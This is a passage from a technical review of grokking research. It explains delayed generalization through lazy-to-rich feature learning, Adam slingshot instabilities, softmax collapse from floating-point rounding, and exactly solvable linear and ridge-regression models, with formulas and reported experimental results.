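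Multiplying the network's output by a large number $\alpha$ also makes training lazy, because small movements of the weights then change the output a lot. Great width makes training lazy by spreading the movement across many units. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a simple linear network in which each of $p$ hidden units moves by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, and together they produce a full-sized change in the output. They combine these cases into a single ratio, the size of the starting weights relative to the size of the target. Shrinking the target therefore makes training lazy too. In a two-layer network, Kumar and colleagues found that doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as quadrupling $\alpha$.

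The change from ordinary learning to grokking is gradual. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) counts a run as grokking if the network takes longer to generalize after fitting the training set than it took to fit it. By this definition, grokking began once the starting weights reached about 3 times their original size on a task from the physics of magnetism, but only 0.4 times on modular addition. This fits the earlier finding that arithmetic networks grok from ordinary starting weights while image classifiers need larger ones.

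### A network that learns a quadratic function

To study the switch mathematically, Kumar and colleagues used a two-layer network with $N$ hidden neurons and a target that depends on a single direction $\beta$ in the input:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_i + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\right], \quad h_i = w_i\cdot x, \qquad y(x) = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$$

Each input is a list of $D$ random numbers. The researchers trained the network with plain gradient descent on the squared error, without weight decay. If the network is wide, its starting kernel is

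$$K(x,x') = x\cdot x' + \epsilon^2 (x\cdot x')^2$$

The first term favors linear functions, which are useless for this target. The second term can represent the target, but it treats every product of two inputs alike. There are about $D^2/2$ such products, so a network with fixed features needs on the order of $D^2$ examples. A network that learns features can turn its weights toward $\beta$, which has only $D$ entries, so it can learn the target from on the order of $D$ examples. For $D = 100$, that is roughly 100 examples instead of 10,000.

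Kumar and colleagues expected grokking between these two training-set sizes, where a network can generalize only by learning features. In their experiment, a network trained on 50 examples never generalized, one trained on 120 grokked, and with 500 examples the training and test losses fell together.

The test loss in this model is exactly the sum of three terms:

$$\frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2 - \alpha\epsilon\,\mathrm{Tr}\,M}{D}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2D^2}\left\lVert \alpha\epsilon M - \beta\beta^\top\right\rVert^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2$$

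Here $\bar w$ is the average of the neurons' weight vectors and $M$ is the average of $w_i w_i^\top$. The first term is small when the weights have the right overall size, the second when they point along $\beta$, and the third when the linear parts of the neurons cancel. In the run that grokked, the third term grew first. The network was fitting its training examples with the linear functions that its kernel favors, which raised the test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the weights began to line up with $\beta$ and the test loss fell.

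A larger $\alpha$, which slows feature learning, lengthened the delay, and a small $\alpha$ removed it. At very large values of $\alpha$, the network stayed close to the fixed-kernel solution and had a poor final test loss. A smaller $\epsilon$, which makes the starting kernel less suited to the target, also lengthened the delay, but it led to a lower final test loss because the network had to learn better features.

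For other tasks, Kumar and colleagues measure this fit, which they call kernel-task alignment, as

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

where $y$ is the list of correct answers and $K$ is the table of kernel values for all pairs of examples. The result is high if examples that the starting kernel treats as similar also have similar answers. To vary it directly, the researchers ranked patterns of answers (the kernel's eigenvectors) by how easily the starting kernel fits them, then used one pattern at a time as the training labels. With the easiest pattern, the two losses fell together. With the 70th the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized from the same amount of data.

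### Grokking with a rising weight norm

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the table, squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Training accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 epochs, and test accuracy followed at 3,000 to 4,000. The weight norm rose during training, as it did with the quadratic target.

These runs add to the evidence that the norm doesn't have to fall for grokking to occur. They are weaker evidence against circuit efficiency, because Varma and colleagues developed that explanation for training with weight decay. The delay was also short compared with the classic cases, and the test set had only about 53 sums.

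Kumar and colleagues also tested two networks in which other researchers had already found grokking. On MNIST, they kept the large starting weights of *Omnigrok* but scaled down the output. The delay shrank steadily and disappeared at $\alpha = 0.0001$. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the delay disappeared at $\alpha = 0.15$. So large starting weights are only one way of producing the delay.

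When Kumar and colleagues compared the transformer's loss with that of its linear approximation, the two separated early in training, long before generalization, so the transformer result doesn't show that the network was lazy before it grokked. They attribute the early separation to weight decay, and conclude that a switch from lazy to rich training is "sufficient but not necessary" for delayed generalization. Changing $\alpha$ also changes how quickly a network becomes confident in its training answers, which could affect the delay even if the features were never fixed.

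### How long does the lazy phase last?

Lyu and colleagues proved that a long lazy phase can end in a sharp switch. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. They start the weights at $\alpha\theta_0$, where $\theta_0$ is a fixed list of weights and $\alpha$ is now the scale of the starting weights, and they apply a small weight decay $\lambda$. At first the weights shrink while barely changing direction:

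$$w(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\theta_0$$

As long as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is much larger than 1, a tiny change of direction moves the output enough to fit the training set, so the features stay almost fixed apart from their overall size. The factor reaches 1, which means that weight decay has undone the inflated start, at

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$$

Just before this time, the network makes the same predictions as the best classifier achievable with its starting kernel. Shortly afterward, it reaches a solution that meets the standard first-order conditions for maximizing the margin relative to its weight norm. As $\alpha$ grows, the switch takes up a smaller share of the total time, which explains why test accuracy can rise so abruptly. A parallel theorem covers regression, where the late solution has a small norm.

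This changes the role of the weight norm in *Omnigrok*. A homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so large weights affect generalization through the path that training takes, not by making good solutions unavailable.

In one example from Lyu and colleagues, a model sees 5% of the entries in a multiplication table with 97 rows and columns. In the lazy phase, it fits those entries and fills in zero everywhere else, except where it has seen the mirror-image entry. In the rich phase, the pull toward a small norm favors tables with a simple structure, and a multiplication table is about as simple as possible, since every row is a multiple of the same list. The model fit its training entries after about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. With their settings ($\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a learning rate of 0.1), the formula gives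 about 230,000 steps, which is too early by a factor of about four, though the theorem is exact only in the limit of very large $\alpha$.

A late switch helps only if the later solution suits the data better than the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task that suits the starting kernel, and a model trained on 32 examples first reached 100% test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50%, which is chance. They call this "misgrokking".

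The theorem needs weight decay. Without it, the margin still grows under cross-entropy, but extremely slowly. Lyu and colleagues sped up their modular addition run by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Test accuracy rose from near 0 to 100% between about $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$ units of equivalent training time. Margin growth without weight decay is therefore much too slow to explain the division run of Power and colleagues, at least under plain gradient descent (their run used Adam).

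### Why fixed features fail at modular addition

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues doesn't explain why the lazy solution is so poor on modular arithmetic. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the task's symmetry. Nothing marks the symbols as numbers, so shuffling them in the table makes the task no easier or harder, on average, for a network with random starting weights. The network's starting kernel therefore has to work equally well for addition and for every shuffled version of it.

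Fixed features can't do that. A kernel method can only combine a limited set of functions, which grows with the number of training examples, and the shuffled tables are too varied for a small set to fit them all. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that if the training set is smaller than some constant fraction of the $p^2$ sums, the expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. They also proved that, in a regression version of the task, a wide enough network can fit its training set perfectly with its starting kernel, which means it can memorize a small training set while still failing on the other sums.

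Learned features need less data. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about $p^{5/3}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a two-layer network to generalize if its margin is close to the largest possible given the size of its biggest weight. The required share of the table therefore shrinks as $p$ grows, but with fixed features it does not.

The paper describes the lower limit in one place as nearly all the data, but the theorem only guarantees a constant fraction of unspecified size. So we can't use it to determine, for example, whether 30% of the table for modulus 113 is too little for a fixed kernel. The theorem also concerns squared error, and a model can have a large squared error and still give the correct answer the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues say that a similar limit on classification accuracy remains unproved.

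Their experiments support the explanation more directly. In two-layer networks, the kernel hardly changed until the network had fit the training set, then changed drastically. Starting from smaller weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy, although both then rose more slowly. Mohamadi and colleagues report that simple transformers also leave the lazy regime only after overfitting, whereas Kumar and colleagues saw theirs leave it early. The strength of weight decay may explain the difference.

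### Can regression grok without weight decay?

Boursier and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. But Kumar and colleagues report grokking without weight decay in regression on a quadratic target. Boursier and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that grokking can occur without weight decay, but don't discuss its regression result.

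Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of fitting the training set. In the two-phase theory of Boursier and colleagues, training first reaches a point where the gradient of the training loss is zero, and after that only weight decay changes the weights.

Kumar and colleagues use a looser standard. They describe the early fit as imperfect and say generalization comes after the training loss is already low. In their run on addition modulo 23, which used a regression loss, the training loss was still about 0.06 when training accuracy reached 100%, and it kept falling toward zero. The gradient had not vanished, so it could still change the features. Both groups can therefore be right about plain gradient descent. Without weight decay, a network trained with a regression loss can generalize late if some training loss remains, but not once the loss is exactly zero. The molecule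 experiment in *Omnigrok*, which also grokked without weight decay, may have the same explanation.

Boursier and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general statement, though, because it holds only if nothing else, such as noise, moves the weights after a perfect fit. Lyu and colleagues describe a result by Li and colleagues (2022) on regression without weight decay, in which the training algorithm adds fresh random noise to the correct answer at every step. A simple model has to recover a list of numbers that are mostly zero. With a small learning rate $\eta$, it first settles near a solution that fits the training set perfectly but has a large test error. The noise keeps the updates nonzero even at a perfect fit, and over about $1/\eta^2$ steps it moves the model to flatter solutions, where the test error approaches zero. If $\eta$ is 0.001, that is on the order of a million steps. Millidge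 suggested this kind of drift in the addendum to *Grokking Grokking*.

### What makes the features change?

Saying that a network switches to learned features doesn't explain what causes the switch. The remaining training loss, weight decay, the slow growth of the margin and noise can each do it, on very different timescales. Kumar and colleagues point to another cause, which is the difficulty of the task itself. In nearly lazy training with squared error, the distance that the weights have to travel is roughly

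$$|w-w_0|^2 \sim y^\top K^{-1} y$$

The weights have to move further when the starting kernel is poorly suited to the answers. They may have to move so far that the linear approximation breaks down, so a sufficiently hard task forces a network out of the lazy regime.

Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks all the weights, even when this changes the kernel. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. They cite a proof that weight decay changes the kernel at a rate proportional to the strength of the decay, which would explain why the time to generalize is often inversely proportional to weight decay.

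The size of the updates matters too. Lyle and colleagues trained transformers on a fifth of a modular addition table at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. When they raised the rate to 0.01, many neurons changed which inputs they responded to, and the networks grokked. Raising it to only 0.001 changed the features little, and the networks did not grok. A network can therefore still learn new features long after it has memorized the training set.

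None of this determines whether the new features will be useful. Lyle and colleagues held the weight norm constant in transformers with layer normalization, and these models did not generalize even when the updates were large. They traced the failure to unusually large inputs to the attention layer, which made attention hard to train.

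## What part do optimizer instability and rounding errors play?

Power and colleagues' division run generalized without weight decay, but it used Adam, which can become unstable very late in training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found that jumps in test accuracy often come with this instability. Later work traced the instability to rounding errors.

### The slingshot cycle

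Adam updates each weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ keeps the steps about the same size as the gradients shrink, until the gradients are as small as $\epsilon$. Adam therefore keeps moving the weights long after plain gradient descent would have nearly stopped.

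Thilak and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using Adam without weight decay. Training accuracy was high by about step 300, but test accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. Once the network had fit the training set, it went through the same cycle again and again, which they called a slingshot:

1. The last layer's weights grow rapidly while the training loss stays very low. The network's internal features hardly change.
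2. The loss spikes, and the network gets some training examples wrong.
3. The last layer's norm levels off, and the features change quickly.
4. The network fits the training set again, often with higher test accuracy, and the growth resumes.

Slingshots and generalization appeared together on all 18 arithmetic datasets tested with this setup. When $\epsilon$ was raised to $10^{-5}$, the slingshots disappeared and the network did not generalize within 500,000 steps. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, neither slingshots nor grokking appeared in 1.5 million steps.

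Neither comparison isolates the effect of the spikes, though. A larger $\epsilon$ also shrinks Adam's steps when gradients are tiny, and gradient descent barely changes the weights at that stage, so these networks may have stopped learning. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which limiting the size of the gradient made the spikes smaller and delayed generalization but did not prevent it.

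Grokking also occurs without Adam. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. Manir and Rupa, in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used cross-entropy, momentum and weight decay. Their plain network fit its training set by step 1,000 but did not pass 99% test accuracy until step 33,000.

Thilak and colleagues limited their claim to training without explicit regularization, and found that weight decay led to similar generalization much sooner. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the best test accuracy usually came after the slingshots began, but sometimes before. The researchers suspected that the growing weights reach a sharply curved part of the loss surface, which moves them abruptly elsewhere, but said they had no satisfactory theory.

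### A loss that rounds to zero

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked why networks so often fail to grok without weight decay. (The survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola mistakenly credits this work to Beck and colleagues.) Their answer starts with a shortcut in the cross-entropy loss. If the correct answer's logit is ahead of a single wrong answer's by $m$, the loss is

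$$L = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

If the correct answer's logit leads by 5, doubling every logit raises the lead to 10 and cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045 without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues call lowering the loss this way naive loss minimization. In many networks, making all the weights larger has the same effect, so the gradient increasingly pushes the weights in the direction they already point. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means an exact match.

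The lead keeps growing until the computer can no longer calculate the loss. With several wrong answers, the same formula holds if

$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - \log \sum_{\text{wrong } j} e^{z_j}$$

To calculate the loss, standard software adds $e^{-m}$ to 1. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so a term smaller than $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, disappears when the computer adds it to 1. The term $e^{-m}$ is this small once $m$ exceeds 16.6. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1 and the computed loss is exactly zero, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

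Only part of the gradient vanishes. For the correct answer's logit, the gradient is its probability minus 1, which rounds to zero. For a wrong answer's logit, the gradient is that answer's probability, which the computer can still represent because it doesn't have to add it to 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give an example with three possible answers:

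| Logit | Exact gradient | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (correct) | $-3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| −9 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| −9 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ |

Prieto and colleagues sometimes describe the whole gradient of a collapsed example as zero, but their equations agree with this table. To check that losing the correct answer's gradient is enough to stop learning, they multiplied the correct logits by zero from epoch 6,000 onward in a network that was already generalizing. Test accuracy stopped improving. This change only roughly imitates rounding, because it also changes the loss.

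### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is higher precision. Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped as examples collapsed. It stopped earlier with 16-bit arithmetic and later with 64-bit. When trained on only 40% of the addition table, the network never started to generalize, even with 64-bit arithmetic.

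Their second remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, softmax gives the correct answer a probability of 99.999997%, while StableMax gives it $10/(10+0.1+0.1)$, or 98%. With StableMax, a network trained on 40% of the addition table grokked without weight decay, and its weight norm rose substantially. But StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding, so this result doesn't show that rounding was the only obstacle.

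The third remedy removes the part of the gradient that points along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{w \cdot \nabla L}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Training with this perpendicular gradient, written ⊥Grad, prevents a network from lowering its loss just by enlarging its weights. With ⊥Grad, training and test accuracy rose almost together, and test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps in the gradient descent version. On modular addition, networks trained with ⊥Grad also generalized faster than those trained with the best weight decay setting that Prieto and colleagues tried.

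### Does this explain the delay?

Prieto and colleagues claim that scaling up the logits delays generalization and that the resulting collapse can prevent it altogether. The second claim has better support than the first.

Rounding errors aren't necessary for the delay. Networks trained with StableMax still generalize late. Barron and colleagues note that Nanda's and Varma's teams used 64-bit arithmetic to avoid these errors, and those teams' networks showed long delays too. The clearest comparison is in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), which reports runs on arithmetic modulo 59 with the weight norm held constant. At a norm of 62, no examples collapsed, and the median time to grok was 12,750 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and 12,160 in 64-bit.

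At a norm of 68, rounding seemed to help. The 32-bit networks grokked after about 25,400 steps, while the 64-bit networks had not grokked after 60,000. The 32-bit networks grokked even with 31% of examples collapsed, so collapse doesn't always prevent grokking.

The evidence that logit scaling causes the delay comes mainly from ⊥Grad. However, a small step at right angles to the weights barely changes their norm, so ⊥Grad also keeps the norm nearly constant. Truong and colleagues had found that the norm strongly affects the time to grok, and Lyle and colleagues attributed much of its effect to the relative size of updates. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of logit scaling from these effects of the norm, and Prieto and colleagues leave the role of the effective learning rate for later work.

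How easily a network can memorize its training data also affects grokking. Prieto and colleagues represented each number by a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own separate symbol. The shorter codes made the examples harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together.

Their account also helps explain why some networks grok with squared error and no weight decay. Squared error gives each logit a target, so the loss eventually rises if the logits keep growing. But this isn't sufficient for grokking, because networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

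### How rounding causes slingshots

Prieto and colleagues left open whether collapse causes slingshots. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, a different team from the one behind *Omnigrok*, argue that it does. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits add up to zero. The last layer has one row of weights for each answer, and the average of these rows therefore stays fixed under gradient descent. Collapse breaks this balance, and the effects build up:

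1. The surviving gradients push the average row away from the average of the features that feed into the last layer.
2. The features then move away from the average row, which strengthens the next push. Both averages grow exponentially.
3. The growth affects examples unevenly, until the correct answer's lead on some example falls back below the rounding threshold and its gradient reappears.
4. Adam's running average $v$ has become tiny in the meantime, so the returning gradient produces a very large step.

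In one run, typical updates to the last layer jumped from about $10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-4}$, and the network's predictions became almost random. Liu and colleagues calculated nearly the same jump from Adam's formula, assuming an average gradient of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ before the spike and a returning gradient of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$.

Two interventions support their explanation. The spikes disappeared when they calculated the loss alone in 64 bits, and also when they subtracted the average logit gradient so that the logit gradients summed to zero again. Adam contributes by making the steps large. When the researchers switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss had reached zero, a spike came at about the same epoch, but the network never recovered. This explains why Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots with gradient descent at ordinary learning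 rates.

On modular division, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Rounding errors can therefore stall learning and, with Adam, restart it. This is probably how the original division run generalized without weight decay, since Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots in nearly the same setup. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes move the network to flatter regions that generalize better, but did not test this.

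### Do slingshots help?

Barron and colleagues rewrote the cross-entropy calculation so that it never loses the small term. Unlike StableMax, their version leaves the mathematical loss unchanged, so it is a cleaner test of what rounding does. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 31, with weight decay of 1 and the usual $\epsilon$:

| Arithmetic used for the loss | Lead at which it collapses | Test accuracy, standard loss | Test accuracy, corrected loss |
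|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bf16) | 5.5 | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 94.3% | 100.0% |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the corrected loss removed the slingshots and led to faster grokking with all five random starting points. StableMax reached 97.3% in the same test. Subtracting the average gradient, as Liu and colleagues did, reached 97.9% but fell below 50% when $\epsilon$ was $10^{-12}$ or less. That method makes the gradients sum to zero but restores only a small part of the correct answer's lost gradient.

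Slingshots did more damage in a two-layer network trained without weight decay to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. Test accuracy had reached 61% when a spike at about step 1,250 cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, test accuracy kept rising to 85%.

These results conflict with the earlier finding that slingshots accompany better generalization. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to layer normalization. When a network has layer normalization just before the last layer, a spike that enlarges the earlier weights effectively lowers the learning rate, because later updates become smaller relative to those weights while the logits don't grow. This explanation is plausible, but their comparisons cover only the two cases in which slingshots hurt generalization.

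### Beyond arithmetic tasks

Slingshots are rare in ordinary training because weight decay limits the size of the logits, and small random batches make it unlikely that all the examples collapse at once. But individual examples can still collapse. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Most of these were highly predictable, such as the parts of "example.org".

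That model's logits grew more at higher precision. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss. Liu and colleagues think that the unequal frequencies of words drive the growth and that rounding partly limits it. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same rounding error in another kind of language model training. Correcting it made much less difference than other numerical fixes because the affected gradients are very small.

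The remedies that produce grokking on arithmetic don't reliably improve larger models. Prieto and colleagues found that StableMax lowered accuracy on ImageNet photographs from 69.3% to 65.9%. ⊥Grad raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 60.0% to 62.7%, but did not help on ImageNet.

Barron and colleagues say that such extreme leads are uncommon in standard large-scale training. But a lead of 5.5, the threshold for bf16, corresponds to a probability of only 99.6%. Many language models do most of their calculations in bf16 but compute the loss in 32 bits, which prevents frequent collapse.

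## What do exactly solvable models show?

A real network has too many interacting weights to calculate its grokking delay from first principles. Several teams have therefore studied models simple enough that they can work out the whole course of training, or at least prove limits on it. The simplest is linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Even this model can generalize long after it fits its training data.

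### A delay from leftover directions

When a linear model has more weights than training examples, the examples constrain only some directions in weight space. Moving the weights along any other direction changes none of the training outputs, so the training loss has no gradient in that direction.

The calculation is easiest if the correct output is always zero. The correct weights are then zero too, and whatever remains of the starting weights is error. Let $u$ be the part of the weights along a direction that the data constrain with strength $s$, and let $v$ be the part along a direction that they don't constrain. With weight decay $\lambda$ and very small steps,

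$$\dot u = -(s+\lambda)\,u, \qquad \dot v = -\lambda\, v$$

so both parts shrink exponentially, but at very different rates. If $s = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, $u$ takes about 5 time units to fall below 1% of its starting value, and $v$ takes about 5,000. The training loss depends only on $u$, while the test loss depends on both. The model therefore fits its training examples about a thousand times sooner than it generalizes.

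If the correct weights aren't zero, $u$ settles close to its correct value, but $v$ still shrinks to zero. The model then generalizes only if zero is close enough to the correct values of the weights that the data don't constrain.

### Bounds for ridge regression

Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this result for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. For any rule that the model can represent, the training error falls below a chosen level $\varepsilon$ early on, while the test error stays above a chosen level $c$ for much longer and eventually falls below $\varepsilon$ too. The theorem requires enough examples, many more weights than examples, and weak weight decay.

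Let $t_1$ be the last step at which the training error is still at least $\varepsilon$, and $t_2$ the first step at which the test error is down to $c$. With high probability,

$$t_1 \le \frac{1}{2\eta s}\,\ln\frac{6b^2\lVert w_0\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/\mu}+\lVert w^*\rVert\right)^2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ the number of weights and $n$ the number of examples. The starting weights $w_0$ have standard deviation $\nu$, and $w^*$ are the correct weights. The features of any input have a length of at most $b$, and their mean square along any direction is at least $\mu$. Now $s$ is the strength of the weakest direction that the data constrain. Weight decay appears only in the second bound, so weakening it can make the delay arbitrarily long.

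In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. For these settings, a version of the bounds for normally distributed inputs gives at most about 1,500 steps to fit the data and at least about 12,000 to generalize. But the experiment counted any test error below 0.01 as generalizing, and a model that always outputs zero would have an error of about 0.001 on this task. The runs are therefore better evidence that random starting weights fade away than that a model learns a rule. The theorem goes further than the experiment because it also covers harder cases, in which $\varepsilon$ is well below the error of a model that outputs zero.

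The formulas also show how to shorten or remove the delay. Its length is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights. Starting the weights at zero removes the delay, because the leftover directions then contain nothing that has to fade. In this model, training from zero without weight decay leads to the same solution that training with weak weight decay reaches late.

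Ridge regression reproduces the early fit, the long wait and the eventual generalization, but its test error falls smoothly, without the flat stretch seen before test accuracy rises in grokking. Xu and colleagues recovered a plateau only by counting predictions as right when their error was below a threshold. Ridge regression also can't learn features, which is a serious gap for modular addition, given the limits that Mohamadi and colleagues proved for fixed features.

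Irrelevant inputs can also lengthen the delay. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui added meaningless values to each input, a technique they call concealment, and the gap between fitting and generalizing grew. The linear calculation suggests that this happens because each irrelevant input adds a weight that the data may constrain poorly. The researchers also found grokking in Gaussian processes, which make predictions by weighing many possible functions against the data, and where training only tuned a few settings. They propose that a delay can arise in any model whose training trades off error against complexity. These results show that grokking doesn't require a neural network, but they don't show that the delay in modular arithmetic has the same cause.

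### Delayed accuracy with no change of strategy

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found delayed generalization even without weight decay or weight directions left undetermined by the training data. They trained a linear model to imitate another linear model on random inputs, with more training examples than input features. Only the correct weights fit such data perfectly, so there is no memorizing solution.

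The delay arises because the two losses count the same errors differently. If $e_i$ is the error in the weights along direction $i$ and $s_i$ is how much the training inputs vary in that direction, then

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_i s_i e_i^2, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \sum_i e_i^2$$

Training removes the error slowly in directions where $s_i$ is small. Late in training, most of the remaining error is in those directions, where it hardly affects the training loss but counts fully in the test loss. Let $r$ be the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. For $r$ below 1, Levi and colleagues derived

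$$L_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{L_{\text{train}}}{(1-\sqrt r)^2}, \qquad \text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{2\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt r}$$

They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a small threshold, and measured the delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.01, the formulas give:

| Inputs per example ÷ examples ($r$) | Test loss ÷ training loss | Delay in steps |
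|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 720 |
| 0.9 | 380 | 56,000 |
| 0.99 | 40,000 | 11 million |

Test accuracy rises late because the test loss crosses the threshold later than the training loss does. Nothing else happens at that moment, so Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artifact of how they define accuracy. Their formulas also matched experiments on a two-layer network with a nonlinear hidden layer.

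This is a good reason not to infer a change of strategy from an accuracy curve. But the model lacks much of what makes the original cases puzzling. Its test loss falls throughout training, whereas in Power and colleagues' division run it rose for about 100,000 steps. Ablations also show that a network trained on modular addition changes how it answers its training examples, which this model never does.

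When $r$ is above 1, some directions have no data, and the test loss never reaches zero. Levi and colleagues included weight decay in their earlier analysis, although Xu and colleagues say they left it out. According to Levi and colleagues' formula, weak weight decay roughly halves the remaining loss by removing the error left by the starting weights. It doesn't remove the error from the part of the correct rule that the data don't constrain.

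### At the edge of separability

The same team then found a linear model that does have distinct memorizing and generalizing solutions. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, considered two classes of points that differ in one coordinate and have random noise in $d$ others. They showed that this is equivalent to a problem in which all points have the same label and the model outputs $S \cdot x + b$. Once $b$ has the right sign, test accuracy depends only on

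$$\frac{|b|}{\sigma\lVert S\rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise relative to the distance between the classes. A ratio of 1 gives 84% accuracy and a ratio of 3 gives 99.9%. To generalize perfectly, the model has to make $b$ grow without limit relative to $S$, so that the noise no longer matters.

Whether this happens depends on the training points. If they all lie on one side of some flat boundary through the origin, the model can keep lowering its loss by using the noise. $S$ and $b$ then grow together, and test accuracy never reaches 100%. If no such boundary exists, $S$ stops growing while $b$ continues, and test accuracy approaches 100%. For large random datasets, the transition between the two cases occurs when $d$ is half the number of examples.

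Grokking occurs just on the generalizing side of this point, where $S$ stops growing only at a very large value. If the noise is also large, $S$ reaches that value quickly, but $b$ takes a very long time to catch up because it grows with the logarithm of training time. The delay grows without limit only near this point and with large noise.

This model reproduces more of grokking than ridge regression does. The test loss rises before it falls, the outcome depends sharply on the amount of data, and the model uses no weight decay. However, its features are fixed and the rule is trivial, since the model only has to learn to ignore noise. Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens near critical points of this kind, where a memorizing solution has only just become unstable.

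Delayed generalization doesn't always require a critical point, though. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies a linear classifier trained without weight decay on data with a fixed gap between the classes. Late in training, the points closest to the boundary dominate the gradient. If one class has more of these points, the imbalance pushes $b$ away from the value that generalizes best, which delays generalization. The other weights keep growing, so the effect of $b$ eventually fades and the boundary returns. This slow recovery still differs considerably from the rise from chance to 100% in modular arithmetic.

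### Embeddings that pull one another into line

None of these linear models learns a representation. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) presents an early theory of grokking based on representation learning. Its toy network gives each number $i$ an embedding $E_i$, adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder, a second network that outputs the answer.

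Suppose the network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14. If its embeddings satisfy $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and gives the correct answer, even if that sum was not in the training data. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. If the embeddings lie at equal steps along a line, every possible parallelogram is present and the network can generalize to the whole addition table.

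Instead of following the full training process, Liu and colleagues assumed that the embeddings move to reduce a simpler "effective" loss:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\,\frac{\sum_{P}\lvert E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\rvert^2}{\sum_k \lvert E_k\rvert^2}$$

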